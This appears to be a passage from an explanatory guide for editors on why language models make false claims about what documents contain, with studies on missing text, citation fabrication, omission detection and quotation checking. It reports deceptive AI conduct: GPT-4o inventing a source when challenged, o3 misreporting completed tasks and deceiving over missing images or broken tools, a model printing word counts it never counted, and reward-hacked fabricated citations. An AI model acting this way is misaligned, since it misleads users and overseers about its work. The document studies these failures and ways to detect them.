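An early error can also lead to further ones. In the GPT-4o case, the model made a false claim about the line and, when the user objected, invented a source consistent with that claim. The ranking of attacks in the Claude Fable 5 session likewise followed a false description of the experiment. This may be because writers who take a position usually go on to support it, and a model trained to continue text will tend to do the same.

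That account is reasonable for both cases, but neither case was an experiment. In the GPT-4o case, the model might have given the same false answer about the line even if someone else had added it. Asking the same question in a new conversation containing only the original file would help test this, because the model's earlier output would be absent. The user does not mention trying this in the post.

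### Text that never arrived

If a page of a contract is missing from the context window, no attention head can copy from it. But the request still refers to the contract, and a question about an attached document looks much the same to a model that predicts text whether or not the attachment loaded. A good answer would point out what is missing, but earlier models often answered the question anyway.

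The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its reasoning model o3 gave a deceptive response in 87% of cases. In another test, o3 needed a web browsing tool that OpenAI had deliberately broken, and 61% of its responses were deceptive. A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or what it had done, whatever the motive.

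These are the clearest results for any of the causes, because the researchers knew the material was missing. The test conditions also resemble common accidents in document work, such as a scanned page with no readable text or a link that returns an error. When a file loads only in part, the missing text is probably harder for a model to notice, since the model has real text to work with and may have no sign that it stops early. The OpenAI tests removed the whole image, so they do not show how often models miss a partial loss.

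Missing text may also explain Illingworth's invented 27%. A record of what the product loaded would settle that better than anything the model wrote afterwards.

### Training that rewards looking finished

Without the image, o3 could not answer correctly. OpenAI points to training to explain why the model answered anyway instead of reporting that there was no image.

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader, which may be another model or a piece of software, can be fooled. If it gives a high score to a report of finished work without checking the work, training makes such reports more likely. OpenAI lists this as one source of deception, along with misleading text in the data from the first stage of training. It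 acknowledges that its model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, reported tasks as complete when they weren't, and made up prior experiences.

This behavior has the same form as a false verification claim in editing. "I searched the whole file" looks equally good to a grader whether or not the model ran the search. But OpenAI's account shows only that o3 made such claims and that its training could have encouraged them. To prove that the reward caused them, someone would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with different rewards.

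In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested the related idea that models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal, such as the number of citations, while doing worse at the goal itself. Naboulsi published the predictions and analysis plan before running any models.

The study used 900 questions about American case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference. Twelve open models from three families answered every question. Each family included a base version, which had only learned to predict text, and three versions from later stages of training. The study asked each question in four ways: on its own, with a request for at least two academic citations, with permission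 to admit uncertainty, and with a request for a longer answer that didn't mention citations. It then checked whether the cited works existed, first using databases and then using a language model with web search.

Asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to 45%, so length alone does not explain the rise. Naboulsi corrected these figures after finding that the first check had accepted some fake references as real. Under the analysis exactly as registered, the rise was smaller, from 32% to 57%.

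By contrast, the three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, falling from 9% to below 1%, but mostly because they stopped citing anything. Naboulsi later added three more models, including a fourth base model that fabricated more when asked for citations, rising from 48% to 72%. It is not known why.

These results are what we would expect from reward hacking, but a more specific prediction failed. Naboulsi expected further training to increase fabrication most for the obscure works, where a real answer exists but a model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication for those works rose from 5% in base models to 57% after the last training stage, but it rose about as much for the well-known works. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models, but the effect was still absent with fifteen, which raised the chance to 83%.

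The timing also fits the theory poorly. Most of the increase had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and has no score to exploit. The later stages, which train on preferences and rewards, added comparatively little.

Naboulsi then built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It favored the further-trained model's answers over the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference almost disappeared, at 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. A careless grader could therefore encourage fabrication by counting references, but the study did not test whether real graders did so.

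Instruction-following could explain much of this. A model trained to follow instructions but unable to look anything up will produce two references when a user asks for two. The same models also cited less often when the prompt said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. With that instruction, 32% of answers included a citation, compared with 68% for the question alone. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", which seems fair.

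The exact percentages are uncertain because the checking system made mistakes and only one person labelled the sample used to test it. In that sample, the system caught 78% of the fabricated citations and also flagged some real ones. The models were open, of moderate size, and had no documents or search tools, so the rates do not carry over to a current commercial model that has been given a file. The effect of the request is still relevant to editors. In the GPT-4o case, the model invented its reference file after the user objected. A model asked where it found something may give a real location or an invented one, so the user still has to check.

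### Why an apology explains little

A model's explanation of its own false claim, such as Claude Fable 5's confession, may happen to be right, but the conversation doesn't record which attention heads were active or which part of training shaped the answer. Wu and colleagues had to measure the heads directly and switch them off to learn what they did. A model explaining its own mistake works from the text of the conversation, which the user can also read.

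The model's explanation also tends to match what the question suggests. If the user writes "you made that up, didn't you?", the model may agree because models often accept a user's premise. GPT-4o was particularly prone to agreeing with users. OpenAI withdrew one version of it in 2025 for this reason, and later reported that GPT-4o scored 0.145 on its sycophancy test, compared with 0.052 for its successor (lower is better). A confession from such a model reflects the user's displeasure and is very weak evidence of what caused the error.

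If GPT-4o had replied, "I'm sorry, I invented that line," the apology would be equally likely whether the model had lost the passage, confused its own edit with the original, or never received the file. An editor needs evidence from outside the reply to tell these causes apart. A log shows whether the file loaded and whether the model opened it. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) describes another method for researchers who can run the model themselves. They run the same question with and without the document and compare which words the model gives high probability at each step. Words that have high probability even without the document probably come from training.

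A model's internal activity may be better evidence of fabrication than anything the model writes about itself. In one of the models Naboulsi studied, a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish fabricated citations from real ones. Given one of each, on questions it had not seen before, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. Naboulsi cautions that this does not show that the model knows a citation is fake. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at the same task, so there was no sign of a general lie detector. People who use a finished product also can't see the model's internal activity.

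### What developers ask for and what training has changed

Developers do not want their models to do this, and some have put their expectations in writing. OpenAI's main statement is the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as covering honesty and factuality, among other defaults, and presents tests of how well models follow it. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the models in OpenAI's products do not yet fully reflect it, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls it a target for behavior. An editor therefore can't cite the Model Spec as evidence that a model followed it in a given reply.

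Changing what training rewards has reduced deceptive responses. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, such as coding jobs without the necessary network access, questions about missing images and searches with broken tools, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The rate of deceptive responses fell from 87% with the earlier o3 to 9% with GPT-5 on questions about missing chart images, from 61% to 11% with a broken browsing tool, and from 47% to 17% on coding tasks with an obstacle.

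Those are large improvements, but the tests closely resembled the training tasks, and the two models also differed in other ways. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of questions that a model should decline because they are unanswerable or lack necessary details. GPT-5 recognized 53% of them, compared with 44% for o3.

OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' written reasoning for signs of deception in conversations representative of ordinary use. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a nearly finished GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that 81% of the flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive cases. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, leaving out sources when its instructions required them. In many of those cases there were no relevant sources to cite, so leaving them out was arguably better than what Naboulsi's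 models did.

Other training methods target different causes. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* proposes training a model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that copies more from the supplied text, so that it trusts the text even when the text contradicts its background knowledge. This would suit quotation and summary better than fact-checking, where an editor wants to know when the text is wrong. Anthropic compared methods for making models more honest, using models that generate statements they believe to be false. The most effective methods were prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples that discourage deception.

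OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that answers the user and then, on request, writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training scores this report only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the score of the original answer. In theory, this gives the model no incentive to defend its answer. Apologies in a chat get no such separate training for accuracy.

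One of OpenAI's examples contains a false verification claim. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts were difficult and that it should approximate. It then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as though it had counted. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

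Across tests OpenAI designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure includes cases where the model behaved well in the total, so the share of failures that went unconfessed must be higher. In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a weak grader that the model could fool. Its answers got worse as it learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them.

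OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and had tested it only on a small scale. Most of the missed confessions came from unclear instructions or from mistakes that the model had not recognized. Confessions may therefore show an editor that a model printed a word count without counting, but if a model has mistaken its own line for the user's, it will probably repeat in its confession that the line was already there.

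## Asking a model whether a passage is in a document

In the GPT-4o case, the model said the line was already there without being asked. Editors also ask models directly whether a passage is in a document, and the wording of the question affects which mistakes the model is likely to make.

To check whether a lease lets the tenant leave on 30 days' notice, an editor can ask the model a closed question, such as "Does this lease contain the sentence 'The tenant may leave on 30 days' notice'?" The model can answer yes or no equally easily. An open question, such as "What is missing from this lease?", requires the model to work out what the lease should contain before it can notice what is missing. A loaded question assumes the clause is there, as in "Which page has the 30-day notice clause?" or "Shorten the clause about 30 days' notice."

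The loaded question is the most likely to produce a false yes, because any direct answer, such as "page 4", implies that the clause exists. The model can avoid implying this only by objecting to the question. An open question can't be answered with a yes, but the answer "nothing is missing" implies that everything that should be in the document is there.

### Questions that take the passage for granted

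Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, measured how much the wording matters. Each test item concerned a fact that the source text did not contain. One version asked about the fact, and another stated it as a premise of a different question. For example, a model asked how many settlements the Normans controlled answers that the passage does not give the number. When asked "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants, what is the total?", the model answers 4,800.

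The source texts were school mathematics problems and short reference passages. Madiraju counted how often each model pointed out that the text lacked the information needed to answer the question.

| Source text | Model | Pointed out the gap when asked about the fact | Pointed out the gap when the question asserted the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | Gemma-4-E2B | 87% | 49% |
| Mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 39% |
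| Mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 72% |
| Reference passages | Gemma-4-E2B | 95% | 53% |
| Reference passages | Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 100% |
| Reference passages | Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 97% |

The largest fall, 42 percentage points, was in one very small model. The two Qwen models did not get worse on the reference passages, which are closer to an editor's work than the mathematics problems are. Madiraju calls those two results uninformative because the scores were near the maximum throughout, but an editor would want scores to stay that high when the question asserts a false premise, unless the models object to almost everything.

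In another experiment, Madiraju found the effect in all four models tested, including a larger one, Gemma-4-26B. Each question added one of two unsupported facts to the same mathematics problem. When the question mentioned that Jones was born in Ohio and then asked for a total in dollars, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the question mentioned that Jones sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. The four models objected 8 to 30 points less often when the added fact could be used in the calculation than when it couldn't. The model could evidently detect that the price was missing, but it often didn't object when the question supplied one.

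A model that uses a fact found only in the question may not be making a mistake. Someone who writes "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may be supplying the price, and a helpful assistant would then use it. Madiraju acknowledges this reading, and no instruction in the main experiment told the models to reject facts that came only from the question. But conditional reasoning can't explain some of the answers about the reference passages, where models sometimes wrote "The passage states" and then repeated the invented premise. Those are false presence claims, which a string match would refute.

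Madiraju does not report how often this happened. The models were far smaller than those in current commercial products. Software scored the answers by searching for set phrases, and a manual check covered only 40 responses. The study is therefore better evidence that the error exists than of how often an editor will encounter it.

Invented answers are harder to excuse as conditional reasoning when the question is about something that isn't in the documents, because the question supplies no fact to reason from. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports how often 35 models invented answers to such questions, using the best settings for each model. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, only seven models did so less than 10% of the time. The best, GLM 4.5, did so 1.19% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, no model got below 10%.

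A model can answer questions about a document accurately and still make this kind of error. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on questions about the contents of a single document within 128,000 tokens of text, but invented answers to 30.4% of the questions about things that did not exist. Most models did worse as the text got longer, though Qwen3-Next-80B's rate of invented answers fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000. The models named in these two studies are openly available and some way behind the current leaders, so the rates are probably too high for the best products of late 2026.

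The strength of the assumption in a question seems to matter too. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims about the world, using questions at five levels, from those that did not presuppose the claim to those that strongly did. With reasoning off, GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy fell from 72.7% at the lowest level to 15.5% at the highest. With medium reasoning, accuracy was higher but still fell, from 78.8% to 29.6%. The models answered from their own knowledge, without a document, so the results support the general point about wording but do not measure how often models make false claims about what a document contains.

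### Asking what is missing

An editor who suspects that a revision has lost something may give a model both versions and ask what is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* with poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software code. They removed about a tenth of the lines from each text and gave 14 models the original and the shortened version. For the poems, the prompt presented the shortened version as a student's recitation and asked which lines the student had missed.

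They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines recall (the share of the missing lines that the model listed) with precision (the share of the listed lines that were really missing):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 penalizes indiscriminate answers. If ten lines are missing from a 100-line poem and a model lists all 100 lines, its recall is 100%, but its precision is 10% and its F1 is 18%.

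The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. Gemini did well on numbers (95.4%) and poems (87.3%) but scored 30.9% on code, where no model scored above 40%. The inputs were short, averaging 5,000 tokens, and a simple program can do the task without error.

Fu and colleagues then reversed the task for three of the models, adding lines instead of removing them.

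| Task | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find lines removed from poems | 32.8% | 30.2% | 73.5% |
| Find lines added to poems | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Find lines removed from code | 29.0% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Find lines added to code | 86.2% | 92.1% | 97.1% |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points lower on removed lines than on added lines. This overstates the difference, because the added lines were about Harry Potter characters and the models were told so in the prompt. A model could pick those lines out of an old poem by their subject, without comparing the two versions. In real editing, an added sentence usually fits the text around it.

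Fu and colleagues suggest that attention is the cause, because a deleted line leaves no tokens in the shortened version for the model to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less.

These results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. A placeholder gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows how many lines are missing and where. The model then only has to find the line before the gap in the original and copy the one that follows, which is an easier task for any reader, including a human.

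The models did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least on poems and numbers. This matters for editing because an editor is more likely to be looking for one missing sentence than for many. Reasoning helped only modestly, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%. The reasoning was often several times longer than the document, possibly because the models were copying out the text again to compare it.

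All of these models are now old. In June 2026, the project page for AbsenceBench (*Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*) still listed the same 14 models and the same top score. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the task on newer models in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, using contracts, code and mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 had the best scores in most settings. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash in most conditions.

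Tong and colleagues mainly studied damaged text, where stray spaces split words into pieces, as can happen when software reads a scanned page. On contracts, the three models got worse at finding missing lines as the number of stray spaces rose, then partly recovered when a space separated every letter. They did worst with moderate damage, which is typical of scanned documents. A model's comparison therefore deserves less trust when an editor is working from a scan than from clean text.

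The leading models of late 2026 don't seem to have published AbsenceBench scores. They would probably do much better than the 2025 models, and a model that can run software could produce a diff. When an editor has both versions, a diff is the right method anyway.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Reviewers often have no earlier version to compare. A reviewer may have an interview transcript and a summary of it, and want to know whether the summary leaves out anything important. A diff doesn't help here because the two texts share few sentences.

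Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI products draft notes from recorded consultations and a model judge may check them. They built 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete and correct according to a list of facts drawn from the transcript, and the other had a single planted error. The error was an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202.

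The study tested eight judge designs. They varied in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated a flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting as half, so a judge that guessed would score 0.50. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

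A reviewer normally has one note and no correct version to compare it with, and under those conditions the judges were nearly useless for detecting omissions. One design flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of the complete ones. The design that did best on the paired measure flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. Rewording the instructions, taking votes over several answers, and using software to search for a better prompt did not produce a usable judge.

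Changing the task worked better. In Fox and colleagues' method, a model first reads only the transcript and lists the medically relevant facts, about 39 per consultation. A further step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether the note contains each fact, and the method flags the note if any critical fact is absent. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow much the same procedure, with room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost. But it flagged a note only by giving it a low score, without naming the missing fact as the longer method did.

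In effect, both methods replace one open question with dozens of closed ones. Fox and colleagues also tested whether the list alone was enough. On a subset of the pairs, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.57 on omissions without the list and 0.63 with it. When the judge had to answer separately for each fact on a similar list, it reached 0.79. An editor who gives a model a checklist should therefore ask for an answer to every item, because a single overall verdict loses most of the benefit.

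Catching between a quarter and a third of the flawed notes is still a poor result for anyone who needs a complete document. In 57 notes, a fact was missing from its proper place but repeated somewhere else. The longer method flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Leaving them unflagged was correct in one sense, because the fact was still in the note. But in nearly all of them the remaining mention was under a different heading, where a reader looking in the obvious place would miss it. Asking about a particular section is more useful here than asking about the whole document.

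The main results come from one family of GPT models, with reasoning switched off for the eight designs. Reasoning raised one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on the same subset, still well below the method that checked each fact. A judge from Google's Gemini family showed the same gap between additions and omissions. The error rates don't apply to ordinary notes. On 261 notes from commercial products, the longer method flagged 51.7% of those with a known omission, but also 22.4% of those in which an earlier review had found nothing wrong. Some of those apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the earlier review missed.

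### How reliable is a plain yes or no?

If closed questions are the best approach, it matters how often a model answers them wrongly. Fox and colleagues' detection rates don't measure this, because an omission could also be missed if the fact never made it onto the list or if the model graded it as less than critical. There appears to be no published test that asks the leading models of late 2026 whether given sentences are in a document, using a known mix of present and absent sentences.

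The closest experiment is a small one in *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025). It gave six models the transcript of a day's proceedings in the US House of Representatives and a passage of one to ten sentences. The models had to return the passage's start and end times, or zeros if it wasn't in the transcript. All the passages came from the following day's session, so zeros were always the right answer. Each model was tested three times on each of 30 passages, for a total of 90 attempts.

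GPT-5 and its two smaller versions made no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro made one, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite made five each, all on passages of at least five sentences. Flash-Lite had the highest error rate, 22% on ten-sentence passages, but that is four errors in 18 attempts.

This is encouraging, and the models are more than a year old. But the test was easy. A speech from another day may share little with the transcript except its general style, while the line in the GPT-4o case was written to fit the scene. A harder test would use sentences that fit the document in every way but aren't in it, or real sentences with a word changed.

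Another of McCammon's experiments suggests why changed words could be a problem. He gave the models slightly reworded passages, with differences such as an expanded abbreviation or an extra "now", and asked for the times of the originals. GPT-5 found the right place 92.8% of the time. McCammon wanted the models to overlook small differences, because he was matching official records to automatic transcripts. But an editor who asks whether a contract contains an exact sentence needs the model to notice them. A model that is good at recognizing a reworded sentence may well answer yes when the contract says "must" and the editor's version says "may".

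*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found no general tendency for models to agree. Braun gave five models legal texts and compared neutral questions, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void", with yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In English, the yes-or-no wording increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often when asked whether they *disagreed*, where "no" means agreement, so they seemed to favor the word itself. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

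Braun's models are old, and classifying a clause is different from looking for one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models lean towards yes on every closed question. They may lean towards no on some, and deny that a sentence is in the document when it is.

### What a yes is worth

Even when a model's error rates are known, the share of its yes answers that are wrong depends on how many of the sentences an editor asks about are absent from the document. Nobody has measured these rates for current models, so the rates below are hypothetical. Suppose an editor asks about 100 sentences, and the model says yes to 99% of those that are in the document and 20% of those that are not.

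| | 5 of the 100 are absent | 50 of the 100 are absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes answers | 94.05 | 49.5 |
| False yes answers | 1 | 10 |
| Share of yes answers that are false | about 1% | about 17% |
| Share of absent sentences that pass | 20% | 20% |

In general, if a fraction *a* of the sentences are absent, the false share of the yes answers is

0.20 × *a* ÷ (0.20 × *a* + 0.99 × (1 − *a*))

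In both columns, the model says yes to one in five absent sentences. This rate matters most to someone looking for invented quotations, but everyday use on sound documents won't reveal it. An editor who tries the model on a mostly sound document will find that about 99 in 100 of its yes answers are right, and may conclude that it can be trusted. People also tend to ask about the sentences they doubt, so the right-hand column is more realistic than the overall quality of the draft would suggest.

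A "no" answer also needs checking. If five of 100 sentences are absent, the model correctly answers "no" for four of them and wrongly answers "no" for about one of the 95 that are present. Almost a fifth of its "no" answers are therefore wrong, and an editor who acted on all of them would delete or "restore" a sentence that was already there.

### A procedure

The question should leave open whether the passage is in the document. "Does this sentence appear in the attached lease? If it does not, say so" is better than "Where does the lease say this?" The editor should paste in the exact sentence and name the version of the document, particularly if the conversation also contains an edited draft. If the editor asks about several sentences, the model should give a separate answer for each, as in Fox and colleagues' per-fact check.

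The editor should also ask the model for the passage's location, such as the page or heading, along with the sentences before and after it. The model may invent the location too, but the editor then has something specific to check, and a correct location saves time. If the question is about content rather than exact wording, the editor checks the answer by reading the passage at that location.

To check exact words, the editor's last step is to search the original file for a distinctive run of words from the sentence. If nothing turns up, the editor tries a shorter run, in case punctuation or a line break has hidden a match. A scan must have readable text before it can be searched. If the search result contradicts the model's answer about exact words in a clean text file, the search result is correct. For word-for-word passages, McCammon advises using ordinary matching instead of the model.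 Matching is cheaper and faster, and it is no more work than asking the model if the editor already has the sentence.

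## Asking a model for exact quotations

A quotation is a presence claim that software can test. Genuine quotations often differ from the source in punctuation or omit words with an ellipsis, so the test has to allow for these differences. Recent models that copy almost perfectly often quote passages that support only part of what they have written, and a text search can't detect that.

### Four ways a quotation can fail

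The least serious failure is a formatting difference that makes a plain search fail, such as a straight apostrophe where the file has a curly one. A search can also fail because it covers the wrong text. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a search for more than five million quotations that a model supplied as evidence about plants and animals. With one category excluded, the search found 93.49% of them. Several categories scored low mainly because the quotations came from summary cards outside the searched text, or because the database stored quotation marks in a different form.

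A paraphrase in quotation marks is worse, even if it gets the sense right, and it can be hard to tell paraphrase from invention. *Quote Verification Approach*, which documents a tool for checking quotations in qualitative research, says the tool can't definitively distinguish the two.

Kim's *How I Caught My LLM Fabricating Its Own Evidence* describes a system that extracted causal links from news articles about trade and tariffs. The model had to support each link with a sentence from the article. It sometimes spliced two sentences from unrelated parts of an article, joining them with an ellipsis as though it had shortened a single passage. Kim withdrew 122 documents because of splices and cleaned up more than 500 in total, including those with other quotations that didn't match. This is one developer's account of one system, and it doesn't give the total number of documents, so it can't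 show how common splicing is.

Joining separate passages can be legitimate. *GRACE* (2026), which describes a set of questions and answers about Canadian law, reports that the model Nemotron often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, skipping those in between. This is a legally valid way to quote a statute, but a plain search for the quotation would have counted it as fabrication. Somebody has to read the words the model left out to judge whether the pieces belong together.

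An invented quotation has no counterpart in the document. Kim's system cut articles off after a few thousand characters, and when the supporting sentence came after the cutoff, the model wrote a plausible version of it. Kim responded by processing only complete articles. An editor can repair a paraphrase in quotation marks by restoring the original words or removing the marks, but if the quotation is invented, the point it supported has no evidence.

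### How often each failure occurs

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, counted these failures in answers to veterinary questions. They gave six models 67 questions based on real queries, with up to ten research articles per question. The models had to support every claim with excerpts and give the source and line numbers. The models produced 12,653 excerpts, averaging 128 characters. Software searched for each excerpt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the unmatched ones into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and inventions. An excerpt counted as an invention if any part of it was made up.

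| Model | Exact match on the cited lines | Same words, but with an ellipsis, a wrong line number or different formatting | Paraphrase | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 16.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
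| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 20.6% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

The study published cumulative rates, and the last three columns are the differences between them. The exact-match rate alone is misleading. GPT-5.4 had a much lower exact-match rate than Claude Opus 4.6, but it used many ellipses, and allowing for them raised its rate from 80.2% to 92.6%. DeepSeek often copied the words correctly but gave the wrong line.

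If a manuscript contained 200 quotations and the models made errors at the same rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would produce about 6 paraphrases in quotation marks (200 × 3.1%) and fewer than one invented quotation (200 × 0.3%). Mistral Small 4 would produce about 47 paraphrases and 29 invented quotations. An editor would soon notice the errors in Mistral's manuscript, but one who checked a random 20 quotations in Opus's would have about an even chance of finding nothing wrong. Software can check all 200 in less time than it takes to check one by hand.

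These estimates are rough, partly because the classifier made mistakes. Of 100 unmatched excerpts that the researchers labelled by hand, it classified 89 correctly and identified 16 of the 19 inventions. Mistral's figures are too large to be explained by such errors. But the invention rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is based on about six excerpts out of 1,983, so a handful of misclassifications could double it or reduce it to zero. In the published table, Opus also scores slightly higher on exact matching than on the looser matching that allows ellipses, which shouldn't be possible if the looser method accepts everything the exact one does.

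Some newer models copy even more reliably. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a short verbatim quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied 1,065 quotations and Gemini 3.8 Flash supplied 682, and all of them were in the guideline section the model had cited, allowing for minor formatting differences. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, 69.0% of quotations were in the cited section.

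The task seems to matter as much as the model. In the clinical study, 96.7% of GPT-5 mini's quotations matched the source exactly. *EVis+* (2026) describes a research tool that uses the same model to summarize findings across collections of scientific papers. Of the tool's 1,338 quotations, 24.1% were verbatim, and another 41.9% were at least 90% similar to a passage in the papers. A further 26.8% were between 60% and 90% similar, which *EVis+* classed as paraphrase, and the rest had no adequate match. The clinical study gave the model a few plain-text sections directly, while the research tool retrieved passages from a search index and had to combine several papers. Either difference could explain the gap. A model that quotes one short document exactly may therefore not do so when it works with many papers.

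### Matching a quotation step by step

A good checking program starts with the strictest test and relaxes it only as far as necessary:

1. Search the source document for the exact quotation.
2. If that fails, normalize both texts and search again. Change curly quotation marks to straight ones, give all dashes the same form, and reduce each run of spaces or line breaks to one space.
3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there. Each piece must be long enough to be distinctive, and the pieces must occur in the source in the same order and close together, for example within one paragraph.
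4. If there is still no match, find the most similar passage and show it to a person beside the quotation, with the differences marked. This is called a fuzzy match.

Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, published a check similar to the first two steps and used it on 90 quotations from documents about grading eye disease. Legal writing needs one more adjustment, because a lawyer who starts a quotation mid-sentence may write "[W]here", with brackets around the changed capital, and this form does not appear in the original. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) leaves the bracketed word out of the search.

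Suppose a lease contains the sentence "The tenant may end the lease on 30 days’ written notice, but not during the first year." Each step accepts some good quotations from this sentence but can also accept a bad one.

| Step | A quotation it should accept or find | What could wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "The tenant may end the lease on 30 days’ written notice" | The same words, used as evidence that the tenant can leave in the first month |
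| Normalized match | The same words with a straight apostrophe or a line break | The full sentence without its comma, if the program also strips punctuation |
| Ellipsis match | "The tenant may end the lease … but not during the first year" | "The tenant may end the lease … during the first year" |
| Fuzzy match | "The tenant may end a lease on 30 days’ written notice" | "The tenant may end the lease on 90 days’ written notice" |

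Normalization should do no more than the document requires. Removing every hyphen, for example, helps with words that break across lines, but it makes "re-sign the lease" match "resign the lease". Ignoring capitalization is harmless in a novel, but contracts often capitalize a word to show that it has a special definition.

The bad ellipsis quotation reverses the meaning of the lease, but no rule about order or distance can catch it, because both pieces are genuine, in order and a few words apart. Such rules do catch splices like those Kim found, which joined pieces from different parts of an article. A person still has to read what each ellipsis replaces.

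Fuzzy matching has a similar weakness. Changing "30" to "90" alters one character out of 55, so the wrong version is 98% similar to the original. Changing "the lease" to "a lease" matters much less but takes three edits, which lowers the similarity to 95%. Any threshold that accepts the harmless change therefore accepts the harmful one too, so the last step should only find the closest passage and leave the decision to a person.

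A language model can help with the search when the wording has changed a lot. McCammon used fuzzy matching to narrow a long transcript to a short extract, then had a model find the reworded passage there. This improved accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points over giving the model the whole transcript, and cut the cost per correct answer by at least 87%.

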